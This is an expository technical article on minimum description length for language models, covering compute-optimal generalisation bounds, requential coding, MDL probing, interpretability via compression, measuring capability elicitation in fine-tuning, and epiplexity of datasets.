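For a fixed amount of computation, there is a best balance between the size of a language model and the length of its training text, at roughly 20 tokens per weight. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, studied models trained at this ratio. Apart from the accuracy lost in quantisation, their bound on the expected loss is

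training loss + C ln V + (Σ + √2)√C.

Here C is the length of the model's description divided by the number of training tokens, and Σ measures how far the losses differ from what the model's own probabilities predict. Losses and C are in nats, units of 1.44 bits. The largest term in the earlier token-level bound was proportional to √C. Replacing √C with C gives a smaller term because C is well below 1.

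With 3 bits per weight and 20 tokens per weight, C is about 0.1. Finzi and colleagues estimate that the bound is then about 1.8 nats above the training loss, which is around 2 nats. Random guessing would give a loss of about 11 nats. They evaluated the bound on Pythia models quantised to 4 bits, but left out the largest model, which has 12 billion weights, because it failed to quantise properly.

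The bound improved with scale, but its largest term, C ln V, stayed the same, because C is the same for every model at a fixed 4 bits per weight and 20 tokens per weight. Finzi and colleagues suspected that larger models need fewer bits per weight, and used the regret of the prequential code as evidence. The regret grew roughly as 600,000 · √N bits for N weights. If this trend continues, it will fall below 4 bits per weight at 20 to 30 billion weights. But they tested no models that large, and the regret is not a valid code for the model. To confirm the trend, they needed a code that described the model without recording its training text.

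### Sending choices instead of text

Requential coding lets Bob train on different text from Alice's, as long as it teaches his model the same things. His model is called the student. Alice has an identical copy of the student and a second model, the teacher, which learns from real text. Alice and Bob agree in advance on the student's starting weights, the training procedure and a random seed.

1. The seed determines a numbered list of candidate batches, all drawn from the student's own predictions. Both Alice and Bob can generate any item on the list.
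2. Alice compares the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to the candidates. She selects one by a rule that makes the selected batch a random draw from the teacher's distribution.
3. She sends Bob its number, and he generates that batch from the seed.
4. Both train their copies of the student on the batch, so the copies remain identical.
5. Alice trains the teacher on more real text, and they repeat the process with the updated models.

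At the end, Bob has the trained student without having received the teacher or any real text. The description of the student is the list of numbers that Alice sent. This procedure is a form of distillation, the common practice of training one model on another's output.

In the coin-toss corpus, the teacher and the student both give heads a probability of 1/2. Any candidate batch will do, so Alice sends only a few bits per batch, however many tosses it contains. In general, she needs many bits only when the teacher has learned something that the student hasn't.

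### Why the length is a KL divergence

Selecting from shared random candidates in this way is called relative entropy coding, and rejection sampling is the simplest version. Suppose the student gives heads a probability of 1/2 and the teacher gives it 3/4. Alice goes through the student's tosses in order, accepting every heads and a third of the tails. Half of the tosses are accepted heads and a sixth are accepted tails, so three out of four accepted tosses are heads, which matches the teacher's probability. If the list begins tails, tails, heads and she rejects both tails, she sends the number 3, and Bob looks up the third toss.

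This is a poor code for one toss, because the number takes 1.4 bits on average and the toss itself takes only 1. Alice saves bits by sending many tosses as a single batch. A typical batch of 1,000 tosses from the teacher has about 750 heads, which makes it about 2^189 times as probable under the teacher as under the student. Alice would have to search roughly 2^189 candidates to find one like it, and a number of that size takes about 189 bits, which is the KL divergence from the teacher to the student for the whole batch.

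| Message | One toss | Batch of 1,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses sent with the student's code | 1 | 1,000 |
| Number chosen by rejection sampling | 1.4 | 586 |
| Number chosen by a better rule, upper bound | 5.9 | 209 |
| KL divergence | 0.19 | 189 |

Rejection sampling takes 586 bits because it must allow for the worst case, a batch of 1,000 heads, which is 1.5^1,000 times as probable under the teacher. *Greedy Poisson Rejection Sampling* (2023) shows that encoding the selected number takes at least the logarithm of this largest ratio in bits. *Data Compression with Stochastic Codes* (2026) explains that rejection sampling does nothing to favour low numbers.

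A better rule, the Poisson functional representation, gives each candidate a random arrival time that increases down the list. Alice multiplies this time by the candidate's probability under the student, divides it by the probability under the teacher, and selects the candidate with the lowest result. This favours candidates that come early or that the teacher finds much more probable. Qiu and colleagues prove that the average message for a batch then takes at most

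KL + 2 log2(1 + KL) + 5.21 bits.

The extra terms dominate for a single toss, but hardly matter for a language model's batch of more than 100,000 tokens. *Rejection Sampling is Optimal for Relative Entropy Coding* (2026) describes another solution. It keeps rejection sampling but improves the code for the number by using each shared candidate's probability of being accepted, which Bob can calculate.

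Describing the student takes about as many bits as the sum of the KL divergences over all training steps. If the teacher predicts real text well, each divergence is close to the difference between the student's loss and the teacher's. The total is therefore roughly the area between the two loss curves, while the prequential code length is the area under one curve.

The teacher should stay only slightly ahead of the student. When the gap between them is small, the divergence grows with the square of the gap, as it did for Alice's rounded coin bias. Halving the gap therefore cuts the bits per token to about a quarter, but the student also learns less from each batch.

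Qiu and colleagues start the teacher and student from the same weights. They generate batches from a moving average of the teacher's recent weights to remove some of the random variation in its training. Occasionally, they reset the teacher's weights to the student's and train the teacher on real text until it regains its previous loss. The new teacher predicts as well as the old one but is usually closer to the student, so later messages are shorter.

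### Larger models, shorter descriptions

Qiu and colleagues first compared codes for transformers with about 100 million weights, trained on 2 billion tokens of web text, individual characters or image pixels. The requential code was 10 to 100 times shorter per token than the prequential code. In total, it used less than 4 bits per weight on all three datasets, while the prequential code used more than 32.

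At 20 training tokens per weight, the description came to about 1 bit per weight, well below what weights can hold. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-style models on random data, where prediction can improve only through memorisation, and found that the models could store about 3.6 bits per weight. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites lower estimates from experiments in which transformers stored 2 bits per weight after seeing each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit after 100 times.

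This means a penalty on the model's description can shorten the total description by even less. For a model with a billion weights, trained on 20 billion tokens to a loss of 4 bits per token, the weights would make up 17% of the total at 16 bits each, but just over 1% at 1 bit each.

The number of bits per weight also fell as models grew, roughly following a power law once the smallest models were left out. Even the total number of bits can fall. Qiu and colleagues trained models of different sizes and measured how many bits it took to describe each one when it reached the same loss. Across the three datasets, the description became shorter as the number of weights grew about a hundredfold. The largest model trained on web text had a billion weights.

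Larger models learn more from each token, so the student needs fewer batches to reach a given loss. Combining up to eight models with 77 million weights each had a similar effect. The models trained on the same selected batches and averaged their predictions, and larger groups needed fewer bits to reach the loss of a single model. But larger models and groups use more computation to generate and learn from each batch. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that this extra computation explains part of the advantage, and that small models might become more compressible if larger ones helped encode their training data.

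### Tighter guarantees

A shorter description gives a tighter bound. Under the formula of Finzi and colleagues, with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, 20 training tokens per weight and a Σ of 0.3, the guaranteed loss is 2.1 nats above the training loss at 4 bits per weight and 0.7 nats above it at 1 bit.

Qiu and colleagues calculated such bounds on web text for models with up to a billion weights. Their bounds from the requential code were tighter than those from 4-bit quantisation, even though they assumed that quantisation caused no loss of accuracy. The requential bounds also tightened as models and data grew together. With the data fixed at 2 billion tokens, they still tightened as models grew, whereas 4-bit quantisation was competitive only for small models. Newer methods that quantise to about 1 bit might narrow the difference, but their loss of accuracy would loosen their bounds.

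The smallest gap they report is 0.26 nats, for a model with 247 million weights trained on OpenWebText. By the formula, this corresponds to a description of less than half a bit per weight. But that model predicts one character at a time from a set of 96, so the gap is per character. Over a token of four characters it would come to about 1 nat, which is closer to the 1.8 nats per token in Finzi and colleagues' example.

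The length of the code also reflects memorisation. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, its training loss kept falling but its description kept growing. The guarantee was best after about one pass, because beyond that the longer description outweighed the better fit.

### Measuring a message that nobody sends

These results come from calculated code lengths, because sending an actual message would usually be impossible. One bit per weight, at 20 tokens per weight, is 0.05 bits per token. A batch of 524,288 tokens then has a KL divergence of about 26,000 bits, so Alice would have to generate around 2^26,000 candidates to select one. Decoding is much easier because Bob generates only the selected batches, which takes about as much work as an ordinary training run.

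Alice could divide each batch into blocks and select them one at a time. With blocks of 200 tokens, the divergence is 10 bits per block, so she needs about 1,000 candidates for each. Encoding would still take about 700 times as much computation as ordinary training, and the extra terms would add as many as 12 bits to each block, enough to more than double the description.

The Occam bound requires only that a short code exist, so researchers don't have to do this search. They can draw each training batch directly from the teacher and add up the KL divergences, since the student would learn from the same distribution of batches either way. The length of a real message would vary by chance, but Qiu and colleagues estimate that, with 99% probability, this variation would be below 1% of the total for a model with 100 million weights.

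Measuring the length this way takes about 2.33 times the computation of ordinary training. Training the teacher and the student takes one ordinary run's computation each, and generating the batches takes another third of a run. If someone has already trained the teacher and saved its weights during training, only that third is extra. Generating text can be slow in practice, though, and *From Entropy to Epiplexity* reports that the requential measurement typically takes 2 to 10 times as long as the prequential one.

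The resulting code describes the student. If Alice distils an existing network into a student, Bob gets a model that makes similar predictions but doesn't have the original weights. A quantised network is also only an approximation of the original, but engineers can produce one from the finished weights alone, whereas a requential code requires a new training run.

The code length is still an upper bound. It can only grow during training, so the total includes the bits that described anything the student learned and later forgot. Qiu and colleagues consider removing these bits an open problem, and they expect better choices of teacher to shorten the code substantially.

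Nobody has yet shown that requential coding can produce a better model. The student minimises the ordinary loss on the selected batches, and its description length does not affect the gradients. Qiu and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether their bounds could guide training.

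## Description length as a measuring tool

Description length can be useful even when it isn't the training objective. Researchers also calculate it to study networks trained in the ordinary way and to compare their training data.

### Probing a network's internal representations

Each layer of a language model represents every word in a sentence as a list of numbers, called the word's representation. To test whether the representation contains the word's part of speech, researchers leave the model unchanged and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict "noun" or "verb" from the numbers. They usually report the probe's accuracy on new sentences.

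A probe's accuracy can be misleading. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "cat", for example, might always count as a preposition. A probe can get these labels right in new sentences by memorising one label per word, even though the labels have nothing to do with grammar.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) instead counts the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the representations. It calculates this with the variational and prequential codes, and tests both on ELMo, a 2018 language model, with 950,000 labelled words. Sending those labels without a model would take about 5.2 million bits. In the table, the first number in each cell is for the real parts of speech and the second is for the random ones.

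| ELMo layer | Probe accuracy | Variational code, thousands of bits | Prequential code, thousands of bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% / 96.3% | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% / 91.9% | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% / 89.4% | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

Layer 0 represents each word without its context. Accuracy there is higher for the random labels, because a random label depends only on the word, while the real label for a word like "record" depends on whether it is used as a noun or a verb. Both codes, however, are shorter for the real labels. Real labels follow patterns that many words share, so a probe can learn them from few examples and with few weights, but it has to learn the random labels word by word. Training with the variational code also removed unneeded units from the probe. Of the 1,000 units in each of the two hidden layers, 33 and 49 remained for the real labels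 at layer 0, compared with 214 and 137 for the random ones.

Accuracy also depended more on arbitrary choices than code length did. At layer 0, accuracy was higher for the real labels in only 2 of the 10 probe designs that Voita and Titov tried, whereas the code length was shorter for the real labels in all 10. Changing the random seed could reverse the ranking of layers 1 and 2 by accuracy, but not their ranking by code length.

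The choice of code can still affect the result. In a second experiment, Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a copy that had random weights above layer 0. One task was to decide whether two phrases refer to the same thing. Using representations from layer 2, the prequential code took 55,000 bits for the trained network and 65,000 for the random one. The variational code took 56,800 bits for the trained network and 54,300 for the random one, which makes the random network look slightly better. A short code also shows only that a probe can easily extract the labels. The language model itself may not use that information.

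### Choosing between explanations of a network

Probing requires someone to decide in advance what to look for. Researchers can search for meaningful features without labels by using a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates another network's activations, each as a sum of a few entries, or features, from a large dictionary. They usually train it to reconstruct the activations accurately with few active features, in the hope that people can interpret each one. But if the dictionary is large enough, every activation can have its own entry, which turns the explanation into a lookup table.

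Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, choose between autoencoders by counting bits. If L of the D features are active and each active value takes B bits, the description of one token's activations takes at most about

L · (B + log2 D) bits.

Describing the language model GPT-2's activations with an autoencoder that has 25,000 features, 65 of them active at 7 bits each, takes 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 activations directly takes 5,376 bits at the same precision. At the other extreme, a dictionary with an entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens has only one active feature, but identifying it takes 1,999 bits and its value takes another 7, for a total of 2,006. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for this case, apparently because they multiplied the 1,999 bits by 7 instead of adding 7. The autoencoder still has the shortest description,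 although its reconstructions capture only 93% of the variance.

The formula leaves out the dictionary. At 16 bits per number, the dictionary with 25,000 features takes 307 million bits. The autoencoder saves enough bits over sending the activations directly to offset this after about 77,000 tokens.

Ayonrinde and colleagues then trained autoencoders of different sizes on MNIST digits and compared the ones that had the same reconstruction error. Large dictionaries with few active features contained nearly whole digits, and small ones with many active features contained dots and fragments. The autoencoder with the shortest description used pen strokes that several digits share.

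Description length can also determine when a combination of two features should have its own entry. Suppose that "red" and "round" each apply to half of all objects, independently. With one feature for each, an average of 1 feature is active per object and the code takes 2 bits. Splitting them into "only red", "only round" and "both" lowers the average to 0.75, so a sparsity penalty favours the split. But each of the three features takes 0.81 bits, for a total of 2.43, so MDL favours the original two. If 45% of objects were both red and round, the split would take only 1.57 bits and MDL would favour it.

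This method only chooses between finished autoencoders, so researchers have to train many of them. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggested adding the code length to the training loss but did not try it.

Later work looks for short explanations of a network's weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced a method that splits the weights into parts and aims to minimise "mechanistic description length". In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to a language model with 67 million weights. They split each weight matrix into simple parts that add up to the original, and trained the split so that only a few parts matter for any given input. To test this, they had an adversary remove the supposedly unnecessary parts in whatever combination did the most damage. They then used the parts to edit by hand how the model predicts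 emotions. They also developed an MDL method for grouping parts that work together, but rarely needed it because most parts were easy to interpret on their own.

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) applies the two-part code to explanations in general. The first part is the explanation, and the second is the correction needed to recover the network's actual behaviour. Because researchers can inspect the network without noise, they can set a limit on the second part and then look for the shortest explanation that meets it. But the length of an explanation depends on what the reader already knows, so a mathematician might need one word where someone else needs a page. Gauderis and colleagues therefore substitute a measure calculated from the network's structure, which may not match how easily people understand an explanation.

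### Does fine-tuning teach an ability or bring it out?

Developers often fine-tune a pretrained model by training it further on examples of a task. If performance jumps, the model may have learned something new, or the examples may only have brought out an ability it already had. The difference matters for safety tests, because very little data might be enough to bring out a dangerous ability that a model appears to lack.

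In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Elizabeth Donoway and colleagues at Berkeley and Anthropic try to distinguish these cases with

excess description length = prequential code length − n · final test loss,

where n is the number of training examples. Unlike the prequential regret, which also includes whatever the model memorised, this measure is meant to count only what helps with new examples. Yang and colleagues object that it therefore needs a test set and can't measure a model's complexity from training alone.

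Two simplified cases show what the measure can reveal. In the first, a model knows every answer in 32 languages but not which language to use. The first example takes 5 bits to encode and settles the question, so later ones take none. In the second, the model has to learn 100 unrelated facts, each with 32 equally likely answers, and each example asks about a random fact. An answer takes 5 bits the first time and none after that. The expected values, in bits, are:

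| Training examples | Existing ability: total | Per example | New facts: total | Per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.05 | 134 | 1.34 |
| 200 | 5 | 0.025 | 299 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.005 | 500 | 0.50 |

With 10 examples of new facts, the model has absorbed nearly 50 bits, but most test questions are about facts it hasn't seen, so the excess is small. The excess per example rises as the model covers more of the facts, then falls once most examples are repeats. For the existing ability, the excess per example falls from the start. Donoway and colleagues propose the first pattern as a sign of teaching and the second as a sign of elicitation, their term for bringing out an ability the model already has.

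Donoway and colleagues' treatment of how much a single label can convey needs a correction. Suppose that 1,024 rules are equally plausible and only one of them gives the answer "yes" to a certain question. A "yes" identifies the rule, which provides 10 bits of information, but it also takes 10 bits to encode because the model gave it a probability of 1/1,024. They also write that the average information a label gives about the rule can exceed the label's entropy, which is impossible. Here the average is only 0.01 bits, because the answer is almost always "no".

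They also calculate that random labels give an expected excess of zero if the model's predictions for new examples stay uniform. A model that memorises the labels and becomes confident has a higher test loss at the end than at the beginning, so its excess is negative.

The companion study, *Bits That Count*, tests the measure on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. It reports that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to a comparable level, and sometimes only a single example. According to Donoway and colleagues' preview of the results, the two patterns appeared in Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion weights. In one experiment, the researchers first taught a model a skill, which reduced the information needed for the later task by a factor of 10 to 100 and changed the pattern from teaching to elicitation. This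 is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed what the model knew. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* similarly reports that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights could close up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fine-tuned one.

The companion study also uses the measure to predict when LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, will do worse than full fine-tuning. LoRA did worse above roughly 1 bit per trainable weight for taught abilities, but at 0.01 to 0.1 bits for elicited ones. If storage space were the only limit, the two thresholds should be the same, and Donoway and colleagues leave open why they differ. Capacity measurements are also relevant to privacy because, as *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) points out, the information an adapter can hold limits how much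 private training data anyone could extract from it.

A small excess doesn't prove that an ability was already there. A simple new rule might take only a few bits to learn, and a different learning rate can change the result. Rare abilities have little effect on the measure. If a rule saves 1 bit on 1% of test questions, it lowers the average test loss by only 0.01 bits, even if those questions are the dangerous ones. Answer formats can also distort the measure. A model that has to write "The answer is 12" first learns the wording, so Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the bits for the answer itself.

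### Measuring the structure in data

MDL normally compares models of the same data. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* uses it to compare datasets by how much a model with limited computing time can learn from them. Among all programs P that run within a time limit T, let P* be the one that minimises

|P| + the average of −log2 P(X),

where |P| is the program's length in bits and X is a random dataset from the source. The length of P* is the data's epiplexity, and the second term, calculated with P*, is their time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures the structure that the program can capture, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to it.

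The time limit matters for data from a pseudorandom generator, such as the million digits that the cryptographic generator produced from a 128-bit key. Without a time limit, a program could try all 2^128 keys to find the one that produced the digits, so their entropy is at most 128 bits. But if the generator is secure, no fast program can encode them in noticeably fewer than a million bits, so their time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits. Their epiplexity is close to zero, because a program that gives every digit a probability of 1/2 does almost as well as any other fast program.

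The generator is short and fast, but it doesn't qualify as P*. P* must also be able to calculate the probability of any given string quickly, which would require finding out whether some key produces that string.

An experiment with cellular automata shows the difference between structure and randomness. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each containing 0 or 1. A fixed rule updates every cell based on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Researchers trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 updates. Under rule 15, the models learned quickly, so both epiplexity and time-bounded entropy were low. Under rule 30, they learned nothing, so time-bounded entropy was high and epiplexity was low. Under rule 54, the loss fell slowly throughout training, and epiplexity was high.

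All three rules are equally short, so a model with enough time could apply them step by step. In another experiment with rule 54, the researchers let a model write out the intermediate rows. With little compute, it did worse than a model that predicted the final row directly. Above a certain amount of compute, its epiplexity dropped abruptly, probably because it had learned to apply the rule. The model that predicted the final row directly had learned structure that substituted for computing time.

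Nobody can search all programs, so the researchers estimate epiplexity with neural networks. They measure a network's description length with the prequential regret or the requential code, and choose the network size and amount of training that give the shortest total description within the time limit. The estimate therefore also depends on the architecture and how well it learns.

### Text, images and new tasks

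With models of up to 160 million weights, web text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small photographs. The photographs contained the most information in total, but more than 99% of it was random detail, such as the exact values of individual pixels. Structure was also a tiny fraction of the total for the other two datasets.

For a trillion tokens, the researchers extrapolated from published scaling laws, which predict how the loss falls as models and data grow. With a very large model, the loss exceeds its eventual minimum by an amount proportional to D^(−β) after D tokens. Adding up the regret gives an epiplexity of

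D · (remaining excess loss per token) · β/(1 − β).

If β is 0.3 and the loss is still 0.1 bits above its minimum after a trillion tokens, the epiplexity is about 43 billion bits. Language again scored highest. Images scored much higher when their pixels were replaced with entries from a learned dictionary of visual patterns, so the ranking depends partly on how the data are encoded.

The researchers suggest that this ranking helps explain why pretraining on text improves performance on many more other tasks than pretraining on images does. That is plausible, but text and images also differ in many other ways. The chess experiment is a cleaner comparison because it used records of the same games in two orders. After fine-tuning, the models trained on the harder order, with the final position first, were clearly better than the others at judging which side was ahead, but about as good at finding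 the best move in chess puzzles.

A comparison of training data for language models gave a similar result. Jiang and colleagues had earlier trained models with 1.3 billion weights on 125 billion tokens, either sampling the whole corpus in its natural proportions or favouring the parts on which the loss was falling fastest. The second method gave better average results on seven tasks and lower losses on two other collections of text. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* calculates that it also gave higher epiplexity. This is partly to be expected, because the method favours data on which the loss falls quickly and the prequential estimate adds up how far the loss falls.

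The researchers stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee better performance on any particular task. Epiplexity measures all the structure a model learns, whether or not the task needs it. For example, a model could learn a great deal from chess games without getting better at translation.
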